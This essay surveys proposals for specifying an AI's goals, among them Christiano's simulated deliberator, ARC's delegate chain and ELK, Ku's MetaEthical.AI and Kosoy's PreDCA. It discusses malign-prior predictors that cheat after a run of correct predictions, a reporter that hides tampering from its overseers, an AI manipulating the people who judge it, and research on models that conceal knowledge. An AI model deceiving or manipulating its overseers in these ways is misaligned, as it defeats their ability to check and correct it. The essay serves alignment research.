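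Christiano later turned this into a general argument about the Solomonoff prior, and Xu wrote it up with examples. Some very short programs produce universes. One candidate is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, would be enough to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. Intelligent beings in such a universe might realize that people elsewhere use simplicity priors, and that these priors give a large weight to a short program that reads certain cells in their universe. They could then simulate Maria and write her record into those cells, entry by entry. The program that reads the cells would then fit the record, and after the last entry the beings could write whatever suited them.

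Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly for a while and then cheats need not be longer than one that goes on predicting correctly. The program contains only the rules and starting pattern from which the beings evolved. The beings came up with the plan to cheat on their own, so the plan adds no bits to the program.

Christiano's definition is unusually easy for the beings to exploit because Maria's deliberation never takes place, so no later observation can contradict what they write. In ordinary forecasting, their first false prediction would expose them.

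The beings still have to compete with honest programs on length. An honest program has to specify where in the universe Maria is, while the beings would imitate only people whose answers matter, which narrows their search. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion of the universes they could try to predict, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Multiplied together, these guesses give the beings an advantage of a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

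*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a different comparison, by Wei Dai, in which the beings live under the same laws of physics as we do. Programs for the real valley and for a simulated valley both need those laws. The program for the real valley also needs our universe's starting conditions and a pointer to our planet, while the program for a simulated valley needs the other universe's starting conditions and a pointer to one simulation. If the two programs are about equally long, each simulation has about as much weight as the real valley, and a trillion simulations together have about a trillion times as much.

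A pointer to one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits, which cuts each copy's weight by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The number of copies helps the beings only because a program for the real valley also needs bits to pick out our planet from very many places.

Wyeth had rejected the argument but now takes it more seriously, because the Solomonoff prior does not assume that the predictor is itself a machine inside the world, a mistake that others might exploit. But Wyeth also says that the hostile universe must have simple laws and that life must evolve there fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment may take many bits. The beings need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

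Other replies are also inconclusive. If many civilizations try to influence the same answer in different directions, their efforts might cancel out. Xu responds that the simplest of them could have most of the weight, or that a hundred equally simple ones could each interfere one time in a hundred. The beings might decide that so much simulation is not worth the computing power, but that depends on how much they have.

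The makers could exclude programs that take too long to run, as a commenter on Wyeth's post suggested for prediction in general. This would remove most simulated universes. Another commenter pointed out that it would probably remove our own universe too, because simulating it takes so much computation. That is a drawback for physics, but not for finding Maria, because the makers wanted a compact program for her brain. More troublingly, the second commenter also said that the remaining fast programs may include predictors with goals of their own, which could predict accurately until a false answer served those goals.

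Christiano thought in 2011 that changing the measure of simplicity might solve some of these problems, but not all of them. Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part about the Solomonoff prior. Nobody has shown that a hostile program would win, and the figures for both sides are guesses. The makers would still need a reason to believe that the honest program is the shortest, and they currently have none.

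### Alone with an unlimited computer

If the definition does find Maria, she is alone with an infinitely powerful computer and a question about how an AI should behave. A reader on LessWrong asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on some obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. He might become resentful, become mentally ill after ten years or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulated copy of him would do the same. The makers cannot just cut out the parts of the brain that produce boredom. Giving Maria entertainment might distract her or change her values. If the simulation stops as soon as she answers, she may think mainly about her approaching death.

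Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power could make herself comfortable. She would probably create an extremely pleasant place to work early on. For company, she could copy herself or make emulations of other people, which are programs that reproduce how their brains behave.

Another reader pointed out that before she gets to the dam, she would have to create people who do not yet exist in her world, organize them into a productive society, and keep both their values and her own from drifting all that time. He thought this was far too much for one person.

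Her first decisions could also influence all the later ones. If Maria begins with a garden and a library, she may become quite a different person than if she begins by creating an attractive companion. The reader who raised this concern compared designing one's own surroundings to taking an untested psychedelic drug. He also suspected that she would be strongly tempted to enjoy herself and put off the question forever. The order of arguments can change where reflection ends, and in this case nobody outside the simulation has chosen the order.

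Maria could also fail to answer by accident, by starting a program that never finishes. The makers could have the computer stop anything that runs for more than a million years. Christiano accepted such a limit as protection against early mistakes, but he ultimately wanted her to be able to run calculations of any length. One suggestion was to give her computer an extra instruction that finds out whether a program will ever stop. No real computer can do this for every program, but an imaginary one can. The instruction would make her number somewhat harder for the AI to reason about.

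*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the makers' technical choices are really ethical ones. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the simulation, but it may also be one source of their sympathy for others. Christiano's definition partly avoids this choice, because the simplest program that fits Maria's record will include whatever part hunger plays in her behaviour, but the makers still have to decide whether to feed the simulated Maria.

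She would also soon realize that she is hypothetical, because her computer is infinitely powerful and no real computer is. Christiano raised this himself, and said that in her place he would probably change his mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Maria might decide that she and her companions matter as much as the families in the lower valley, and answer accordingly. A reader worried that if people's true values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people would care mostly about themselves, and might tell the AI to serve them instead of the living humans who built it.

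A kind Maria has a different problem, because judging what the AI did may require her to simulate the whole Earth, including everyone who suffers there. One commenter argued that no moral person would do this. The suffering is real from her perspective, though living people might not mind what happens in a simulation that nobody runs. If she refuses to simulate it, she has to rate the AI without seeing what it did.

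She could also use the computer to search all possible futures for the best one. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* warns against this kind of search, and names Christiano's proposal as the inspiration for the warning. Unless the criteria for a good world are perfect, some terrible worlds will satisfy them, and an unrestricted search will eventually find these. Anyone who inspects one may be deceived by it. A limited search is safer because it is less likely to find such a world.

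A general answer to these worries is that Maria could notice any danger that a reader noticed in 2012, and she would have far more time to deal with it. But she has to notice it before it changes her, and some of the dangers come in the first few days. Christiano later said that people so unlike anyone in the real world might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours, though he was less concerned about this than about whether the AI could reason about such people at all.

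### Threats against the person deliberating

Because Maria's number controls a powerful AI, many others would have a reason to influence the number, including the AI itself. One reader feared that the AI might choose its behaviour so that, when Maria predicted it, she would settle on a goal that was easy to achieve. The reply was that the makers should reverse the usual precaution of keeping an AI in a box, and instead keep the AI out of the box that contains Maria. Her program should take no input from outside, and she should not simulate the AI until she knows how to do so safely. She will eventually have to simulate it, because she cannot judge its behaviour otherwise.

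In 2013 a LessWrong contributor said he had another argument against the proposal and that Christiano agreed it was serious. He did not give the details because they involved a topic banned on the forum. The general worry is extortion. Suppose a distant agent can predict what Maria will type, and commits to doing something she would find horrible unless her number rewards the AI for serving that agent. The agent does not need to send her a message, because she learns of the threat if she uses her computer to simulate the agent. The agent gains by threatening her if she would give in, but it has no reason to do so if it can predict that she would ignore the threat.

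One reply was that any AI dealing with agents that can bind themselves to a threat could face this problem, whether or not a simulated person chose its goal. Researchers needed an account of how such an AI could make threats against it unprofitable, and in 2013 nobody had one. Another contributor doubted that extortion differs clearly from hard bargaining. He thought the people deliberating should learn to bargain well and avoid stronger opponents until they had. Maria could easily adopt that policy, provided she did so before she used the computer to find out who else was there.

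## ARC's chain of delegates in the AI's predicted future

Christiano's 2012 definition needed Maria to sit at an imaginary computer until she had worked out what the AI should do. Nine years later, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), he tried to remove the need for the computer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that consults people who might really live in the futures it is considering. Each person answers only a small question about whom to trust next. The proposal takes up one appendix, and they did not intend it to be precise or even necessarily desirable. They wanted to show that people might get an acceptable goal from an AI they had built if it could honestly answer plain questions of fact, such as whether Maria has eaten.

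### Choosing a slightly better judge

Christiano and colleagues thought it was far too hard to assess how good the dam's consequences would be, because they go on for centuries and judging them may require concepts that nobody has yet. But Maria can look at what the AI predicts will happen to her in the next 24 hours under each plan, and say which resulting version of herself she would trust to decide for her. In the report's example, the AI can lock the door tonight or leave it unlocked, and the person who wakes up behind the unlocked door has missed a meal. Other things being equal, she would choose the version who had eaten.

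Suppose the dam builder's offer expires at midnight on Monday, and the AI has to decide whether to sign. If it signs, crews arrive at dawn and Maria's angry neighbours keep her up all night. If it lets the offer lapse and hires pumps to deal with the high water, she sleeps, has breakfast and reads half the engineers' report. On Monday, Maria would rather leave things to the Tuesday version of herself who has slept.

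The Maria of Tuesday does not exist yet, so the AI has to predict how she would answer the same question. In its prediction, she has noticed that engineers wrote everything she has read so far. She could spend Wednesday at home finishing their report or in the lower valley with the families, and she thinks the Maria who visits the families will be the better judge.

By Wednesday evening this Maria has heard both sides, but she can't tell whether the flood records are reliable. She considers handing over to a hydrologist she knows, which the scheme allows, but the hydrologist has never met the families. She chooses the Thursday Maria who has gone through the records with the hydrologist's help.

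After three links, nobody has judged the dam. The AI continues in the same way, and a few hundred links later there may be a Maria who knows enough to want a small dam upstream that spares the lower valley. The AI works out which of Monday's options this last delegate would like best. Signing would rule out the small dam, so the AI lets the offer lapse. The AI predicts all of this before midnight on Monday.

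The AI only needs to predict that distant delegates would want to be safe and to have the means to act on whatever they eventually conclude. Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict those delegates' opinions in any detail, so it does not have to foresee the small dam. In practice, it would protect Maria, gather money and influence on her behalf, and leave the hard decisions until she was ready for them.

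This assumes that the AI can keep people safe fairly easily while it does so, and that people can accept a future in which it mostly waits. In the valley, floods kill people in most decades. While it waited, the AI would look after basic needs by present moral standards, which might mean providing pumps and flood warnings, but some people may die who would have lived if it had built the dam at once.

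The real procedure would also be messier because the AI can't guarantee which Maria wakes up on Tuesday. Monday's Maria would have to choose between options with uncertain outcomes, such as a 90 per cent chance of a rested Maria and a 10 per cent chance of one in hospital. Those two possible Marias might then choose different Wednesdays. The report doesn't specify how to combine their choices, but describes the problem as probably solvable.

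### Why Christiano gave up the imaginary computer

Christiano doubted that an AI could reason about the 2012 definition, but the predictions the chain relies on should be easier. An AI that deals with people has to model them anyway. If it plans to gather resources, it also has to reason about later copies of itself, which will use those resources to gather more. Predicting a Maria who hands over to a later Maria, who hands over again, is a similar problem. An AI that could predict nothing about the distant future would do little for the Marias far along the chain, but a rival AI with the same limits could not plan to take that future from them.

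The chain also avoids relying on people who are very different from anyone who exists. Its Marias live in the valley and have an AI that defends them. Ideally, Christiano wanted them to be indistinguishable from the Maria who will really exist, so that none of them ever realizes she is one of the people responsible for settling the AI's goal.

One reader doubted that the chain could manage this. The last Maria might be living a busy life in 2060. To get her opinion about Monday's contract, the AI would apparently have to predict a copy of her in a virtual room where somebody explains it. The copy would know that she was not in the real world. Christiano replied that the AI should ideally ask her only what she wants from her own future. Suppose she wants to plant an orchard in the lower valley, and the AI in that future can't help because it signed the contract decades earlier and the land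 is under water. Monday's AI can then conclude that signing would be a mistake without the Maria of 2060 having to consider the contract.

Christiano admitted that the strong form of this probably can't work. The last Maria may become wise enough to see that something in her past went wrong. If she reports it, the AI will act differently on Monday and she will never exist, so she has a reason to claim that she is content. Christiano thought it was unclear how to handle this.

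The reader also pointed out that a long chain might lead to a future that the AI considers very unlikely and has had no reason to learn to predict. Christiano proposed keeping the delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist. That makes them easier to predict, but it may exclude some of the delegates who would have judged best.

### The diamond and the camera

Maria can't see Tuesday. Before she trusts the Tuesday Maria who slept well, she needs to know that this person really is her and really slept, and she has only the AI to ask. An AI's predictions may depend on facts that its ordinary output doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues use the term eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) for the problem of getting the AI to reveal those facts, and most of their report is about it.

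ARC's example is a vault that contains a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery. Its central part, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they like best. But some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. People would rate the predicted video highly because it looks perfect. The predictor could only get that video right by taking the tampering into account, so it must represent the tampering somewhere.

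The makers could add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people can see what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases too complicated for people to follow.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in the thief's bag. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. When the camera shows only a picture of the diamond, the translator says the diamond isn't there and the simulator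 says it is.

Mistakes in the training data would favour the simulator. Suppose people label a billion cases and get one in a million wrong. The simulator would reproduce all thousand mistakes, while the translator would be penalized for answering those cases truthfully. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong, and training another AI to point out how people might be mistaken. They thought bad labels would be easier to deal with than the tie between the two reporters, which remains even if every label is right.

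A preference for simpler reporters may not favor the translator over the simulator. The report describes a world that runs on the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks individual cells while people see only rough counts and think in terms of objects. The translator has to contain the whole pattern of cells that makes up each object. The simulator only has to model how the objects behave, so if the objects are large enough, it can be both shorter and faster than the translator. The makers had a similar problem, since the shortest program that fit Maria's brain record might not be Maria.

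### Three ways to lose Maria

If the reporter is a human simulator, the chain can fail at the first link. The report lists ways a future can look right on camera but be badly wrong. The people in it may be actors trained to look happy, or tiny computers may control some of their neurons. In any of these cases, a simulator would report that Maria is having breakfast. The AI compares many plans to find the one Maria likes best, so it may well find one that fools her, if such a plan exists. If that plan replaces Maria with an actor, the actor would then choose the next delegate.

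Even an honest reporter would miss some kinds of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues ask only for narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and have a clear answer. They imagine a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world and designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to devote her time to making them. She can examine every day of those five years and find nothing wrong, so no question she knows how to ask would expose the marketer.

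ARC's answer assumes that such manipulation is rare unless somebody aims for it. Before she watches an advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference about which one she sees. Nearly all the versions of her who might have watched different advertisements think that a world full of paperclips is bad. The AI should therefore go by what most of them conclude, even if the one who will actually exist disagrees. This requires it to predict what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, and the report leaves open whether an AI could make such predictions.

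Going by the majority can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that air slightly different from what people breathe now slowly drives them mad. Maria then goes mad in most of the possible atmospheres, so her sane conclusions look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI override the majority when one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. That seems right for air, but it is harder to apply to reading and conversation, because people disagree about which conditions are good for thinking. There is also no majority to follow if half the Marias favour the dam and half oppose it because they heard the arguments in a different order.

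The AI might manipulate the Marias itself, since making those late in the chain pleased with anything may be easier than getting them what they want. The report's remedy is to have people in one possible future judge another. If the AI signs the contract and then persuades Maria to approve, a Maria from a future where it never persuaded her judges the outcome. That removes the AI's incentive to persuade her, but it conflicts with Christiano's wish to ask each Maria only about her own future.

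Small errors could also add up without any deception. Suppose each day's choice has a one in a thousand chance of passing the decision to someone whose judgment has gone wrong, and nothing later corrects it. The chance that the chain is still sound is about 69 per cent after a year (0.999³⁶⁵) and less than 3 per cent after ten. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially inevitable. They compare the chain to a bucket brigade and say people already live like this, because what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow.

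The comparison is fair for Maria's own mistakes, but the AI also makes mistakes when it predicts her. Although it can restart the chain each morning from the real Maria, that won't help her if the AI has already flooded the valley.

### Work on the problem since 2021

In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that ELK could be solved even in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, including 32 prizes for proposals that survived every counterexample published by then. The judges had new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

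In one prizewinning idea, thieves put up a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The room has barely changed since the ninth attempt, so a translator's answer should barely change, but a simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The makers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state has barely changed. This fails if the predictor stores facts as sentences, because adding "not" to a sentence alters it only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes.

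Experiments have since shown that language models often contain information their answers leave out. *Split Personality Training* describes work by Mallen and Belrose (2024) on "quirky" models, in which a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the secret was to write the first few words of a reply and let the model finish it. *MechELK* (2026) claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive.

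These results support the assumption that a model can contain a truth that its output leaves out. They are weaker evidence that anyone could build a trustworthy reporter for Maria, because the researchers could check the answers they were looking for, and a human simulator would also do well on questions that people can check. A 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog still classes ELK as hard to supervise, unlike deception, which has public benchmarks.

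ARC has moved on to a more basic problem. According to its *Competing with sampling*, it reoriented its work in 2025 around understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running the network on random inputs. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher still favours an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to her future self, but calls what to align an AI to the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC had also hoped to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when someone has hacked the cameras. The same researcher writes that nobody has managed to state this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly set aside for now.

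Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and says in the comments that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. One commenter asked how an explanation of a network's workings would stay connected to what people mean. Christiano suggested possibly defining the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in what we observe. He wrote that he had some thoughts about why that should work, but that they were "far from a complete story".

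## Ku's proposal to compute ideal values from a brain

In 2012 Mitchell Porter, a contributor to LessWrong, complained that proposals like Christiano's, in which a simulated person has unlimited time to think, assume two immensely powerful functions. One turns a researcher into a working model, and the other gets the model to solve any problem. The plan is then to ask the modelled researcher how to make a good AI. Porter thought this left out everything difficult about working out what people would want on reflection, which is the problem the proposals are meant to solve. He also expected somebody to build a nonhuman AI before anybody could emulate a whole human brain.

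Porter asked how we would make an AI that was good for the roundworm *C. elegans*. We would study how the worm makes its choices, decide how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI. He wanted to treat people in roughly the same way, without asking simulated people to do the work. Neuroscientists would find the procedure by which humans decide, theorists would idealize it by its own criteria, and engineers would give the result to an AI as its goal.

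His point about timing is weak against Christiano, because nobody has to run Christiano's definition. Another contributor replied that researchers had a workable approach only to the indirect problem, and asked Porter to tell everyone if he found one for the direct problem. The worm example also makes the middle step look easier than it is. As far as anyone knows, a worm has no opinion about how it ought to choose, so it has no criteria of its own for how it should be idealized. People do have such opinions, and a direct method has to find them in the brain and apply them.

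### From brain states to wants

In 2019 June Ku, who came to the problem from academic philosophy, published a detailed scheme of this kind called MetaEthical.AI. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces it as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that nobody could build, because it needs unlimited computing power. Ku also assumes unlimited computing power, along with a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. To avoid the vagueness of prose, Ku wrote the scheme as a program in a language based on set theory. No existing computer could run it on a brain. About 42 per cent of its procedures, mostly the easier ones, had an automated test.

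These assumptions remove the problem of finding Maria, because the program receives her brain as an input, already separated from the rest of the valley. But a causal model of her brain only describes which physical states lead to which others, and what would happen if something changed one of them from outside, without identifying any of those states as wants.

The program therefore looks for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief, preferences and decisions. Each candidate comes with a translation from brain states into states of the algorithm. Suppose Maria walks up to a kiosk that sells cigarettes. We could let her brain run until it reaches a decision and then translate the result, or translate her current brain state first and then run the algorithm. Both methods must give the same decision for every possible input to her brain.

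More than one candidate may pass this test, so *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* adds other criteria. The algorithm should give a short description of how the brain changes from one state to the next and explain as much of the brain as possible. It should also have coherent beliefs and be good at getting what it prefers.

Maria's wants are mostly about things outside her head, and the program has to work out which things. Ku starts from sensory states that refer only to themselves and builds descriptions from them, such as "the cause of these sensations". One reader objected that the same thermostat can switch on a heater in one house and an air conditioner in another, so nobody can tell what it is for without looking at the wiring. Ku replied that what a term refers to depends on the world, but the rule that determines its reference is in the brain. For example, Maria's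 brain might contain the description "the river I hear from my window", and the program could use the world model to find which river that is. This works better for Maria than for a thermostat, which has no such descriptions.

### Higher-order preferences as the corrector

Suppose Maria smokes and wishes she didn't want to. Ku's program would attribute to her a preference for cigarettes and a higher-order preference against having that preference. It then looks for her "rational utility function", the one her decision algorithm would reach if it made decisions about what to value that were better by the standard of her own higher-order preferences.

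Ku first tried to extract these higher-order criteria from the brain and apply them directly, which is close to what Porter wanted. Ku later decided that brains are too messy for this. The current version simulates all the ways Maria might continue and combines their utility functions, so it uses simulated people after all. It resembles the parliament of possible Marias that Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested, except that some continuations count for much more than others. A continuation gets more weight if its decisions about what to value satisfy her higher-order preferences, if its values have not changed for unrelated reasons, and if it is likely.

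Some invented numbers show the effect. Say there are only three continuations, and the program multiplies the three scores together.

| What happens to Maria | Satisfies her higher-order preferences | Free of unrelated changes | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She still craves cigarettes and still wishes she didn't | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.063 |
| She works on the habit until the craving goes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 |
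| She takes a job where everyone smokes and stops minding | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The Maria who loses her craving gets about 71 per cent of the total weight, although she had only a one in five chance of existing. If the program weighted the Marias by likelihood alone, the one who still craves cigarettes would get 70 per cent.

Ku calls the unrelated changes distortions. A reader asked how anyone could recognize them, since what counts as a bias for one person may be a taste for another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in what someone values that does not come from satisfying her higher-order criteria. If a blow to the head removed Maria's craving, that would be a distortion, even if she was glad of it. The rule is clear, but the program can apply it only as reliably as it can identify those criteria.

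Ku's proposal also leaves open Carlsmith's question of why such criteria should have any authority. The theory specifies how the AI should identify a person's higher-order preferences but officially takes no position on what they are. Unofficially, Ku suspects they favor something like reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgments until the two fit together.

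One higher-order preference can also override another. Maria may wish to stop smoking only because her mother shamed her, and may also wish not to adopt her mother's judgments. Ku would treat the first wish as a reason, which the second might override. This is sensible, but it may not settle conflicts in which neither wish overrides the other.

The last step uses a social welfare function to combine the results for different people. Ku describes this as something like finding a centre of gravity among their utility functions. One reader noticed that the first version produced only a ranking of outcomes. If the ranking for the valley puts a small dam upstream above no dam, and no dam above the large one, it doesn't show whether no dam is better than a coin toss between the two dams. Ku agreed, and planned to have people's preferences cover gambles as well as outcomes. The same reader pointed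 out that the combined result could change if the AI counted two outcomes as one. Ku assumed that somebody, or the AI's world model, would supply the right list of outcomes.

### Three explanations of the same smoker

Maria's behaviour alone cannot show what she wants, however much of it we observe. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all her rationality and biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

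Say Maria buys cigarettes on workdays and walks past the kiosk on Sundays. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Maria is | Her values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for buying on workdays and for walking past on Sundays, 0 for the alternatives | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Perverse | −1 for buying on workdays and for walking past on Sundays, 0 for the alternatives | Takes the action with the lowest value |
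| Goalless | 0 for everything | Buys on workdays and walks past on Sundays, whatever the values are |

An AI that believed the first explanation would bring her cigarettes on Monday. If it believed the second, it would keep them from her, and if it believed the third, it would have no reason to do either. The AI can't find out which is right by asking her, because answering is also an action, and if Maria acts perversely, she would answer perversely too. Proposals that take her predicted reply as the goal have to assume that what people say after reflection is a good guide to what they want. The assumption is reasonable, but the AI's makers have to supply it.

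A simplicity prior can hardly distinguish what Maria wants from its exact opposite, even though the perverse Maria looks contrived. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour it produces, and each of the three explanations adds only a few instructions to that description, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Any explanation also has a perverse version, which reverses both the values and the way of choosing and so produces the same behaviour. This version needs little more than two extra minus signs.

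Most people would instead say that Maria wants to stop but gives in to the craving on workdays. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations like this one are longer, because they have to specify how strong each weakness is and when it overrides what the person wants. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the sensible explanation of Maria is 30 bits longer than the goalless one, it gets about a billionth of the goalless one's weight.

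They offer this last step as a conjecture, citing the failure of past attempts and the way judgments of rationality vary between cultures and with the order of questions. The result about perverse twins doesn't depend on this conjecture. Both results assume a reasonable programming language, because program lengths depend on the language.

People regularly guess correctly what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

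### What the inside of the brain adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about behaviour, while Ku's program can also use information about how the brain produces it. Suppose Maria's brain generates one signal for the craving and another for her resolution to stop, then acts on the stronger. The goalless explanation correctly predicts her purchases, but no part of it corresponds to the comparison between the signals. It might pass Ku's translation test by ignoring those signals, but it would do badly on the requirement to explain as much of the brain as possible. The rational explanation in the table has the same weakness, because it replaces the two competing signals with a single value.

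The perverse twin still fits every physical event, because we can relabel the stronger signal as the worse option and say that Maria's brain always picks the worse option. Ku excludes this by requiring the algorithm to be good at getting what it prefers. This requirement is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and hardly anyone would object to it.

It can go too far, though. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes looks more rational if she never really wanted to stop. If the program gives too much weight to rationality, it may explain away the wish that was supposed to correct her. The requirement to explain as much of the brain as possible pulls the other way, because something in her brain produces the wish. The result depends on how much each requirement counts, and her brain can't settle that. (Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to detect the user and infer her goals scores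 candidate goals in another way.)

One reader suggested that an AI could infer preferences from ordinary data about people, without reading them off the brain. Ku accepted that a practical version would have to estimate them this way, but wanted the AI to have an accurate idea of what it was estimating. Such an idea would be useful, but an AI with little data about brains would lose much of the advantage that Ku's method has over watching what people do.

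The same reader asked why an AI with a perfect physical model would describe anyone as wanting things, when it could predict every cell without doing so. He would tell such an AI to model people by their own standards. Ku thinks that physical states which play the right role in a brain really are beliefs and wants, whether or not the AI needs them to make predictions. Even if Ku is right, the AI's makers have to describe that role correctly.

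### People who want their views frozen

Armstrong questioned Ku at a talk in 2021, and Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, raised two objections in the written discussion. One was about people whose social position gives them a reason to stop thinking. Dai suspected that people's basic principles don't determine most of their moral views, and that competition for status has a large influence on them. Dai has also written that people rarely discuss this because admitting they hold a value for the sake of status lowers their standing.

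Suppose Maria's neighbour leads the campaign against the dam. Her friends and standing in the valley depend on the campaign, and she never wants to become someone who could support a dam. Ku replied that status is one of the biases the method avoids, because it follows only changes that come from reasoning that is correct by the person's own standards. Her conscious desires matter little unless those standards endorse them. Ku added that the problem is worse for Christiano, who simulates the whole person, biases included, and can't be sure whether she is growing wiser or slowly going insane.

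This reply works if the neighbour also has a deeper standard, such as wanting her opinions to follow the evidence. But a wish never to change one's mind is itself a higher-order preference, and Ku's method uses such preferences to correct the others. If Dai is right that her basic principles leave the question open, there may be nothing in her brain to overrule the wish. Ku's criticism of Christiano also partly applies to Ku's own final version, which simulates people in particular circumstances too. Ku acknowledges that these circumstances have an influence of their own. The final version gives less weight to simulated people whose values drift, but it has to detect the drift first.

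Dai also objected that Ku's scheme relies on strong claims about what morality is, which he did not find convincing. He preferred Christiano's design in this respect because it leaves such questions to the simulated person. Ku was unwilling to trust anyone's morality that far, since even the most virtuous people of the past turned out to have glaring moral flaws. Christiano's Maria might discover such flaws in herself, but his definition doesn't guarantee that she would. If Ku's theory is wrong, though, his AI may include no one like Maria who is free to reject it.

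*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* is a general warning and is not aimed at Ku. In it, Dai recalls a cryptography internship where his boss asked him to break a random number generator. Someone in another department had invented it and wanted to put it in a product, despite the standard advice that amateur designs are very likely to be insecure. Dai objects to people being so confident in their own theories of morality that they would use them where the stakes are very high, though he has no objection to new theories themselves.

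Ku suggested several checks against error. The AI could show its work and try its methods on unrelated philosophical problems, where people could examine the results. Ideally, it would start with a theory good enough to correct itself. It could also check whether the theory in its program matches what people mean by "ought". But this check requires a theory of how brain states get their meaning, and if the AI uses Ku's, a mistake in that theory could make the check pass when it should fail.

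## Kosoy's proposal to detect the user and infer her goals

Ku's program gets Maria's brain as an input, already separated from the rest of the valley. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, wants the AI to find Maria on its own. In 2022 she proposed that an AI should look for the agents that could have prevented it from existing. If Maria switched the AI on, she is one of them, because she could have left it off. The AI then works out which goals best explain how she acts and adopts them, without asking her anything, either in reality or in a prediction.

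Kosoy called the scheme PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. A precursor is an agent that could have acted so that the AI never ran. The scheme exists only as mathematics and informal argument. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI would:

1. work out which programs the physical world is running, and which of them are agents;
2. find the agents that are its precursors;
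3. discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI;
4. decide which of the remaining precursors are humans;
5. infer their utility functions from how they act;
6. assist them by acting on a combination of those functions.

### Which programs the world is running

The first step comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism. AIXI, the ideal agent that Ku's slogan refers to, describes the world by what reaches its own sensors. Kosoy and Appel argue in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that this leads to odd beliefs. Because "all the pixels go black" is a very short description, a theory in which the laws of physics change when somebody throws a towel over the camera is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, and the agent has to take it seriously. The agent also needs extra bits to describe where in the universe its camera is. A hostile hypothesis, like those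 that threatened Christiano's definition, can gain weight by shortening that description.

Kosoy and Appel's agent views the world from outside, treating its own program as just one of those that the world may be running. Each of its hypotheses covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of programs. Kosoy said in a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 14) that she and her colleagues developed the "infra-Bayesian" part for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one. Roughly, such an agent considers a range of probabilities for each outcome and prepares for the worst case in the range.

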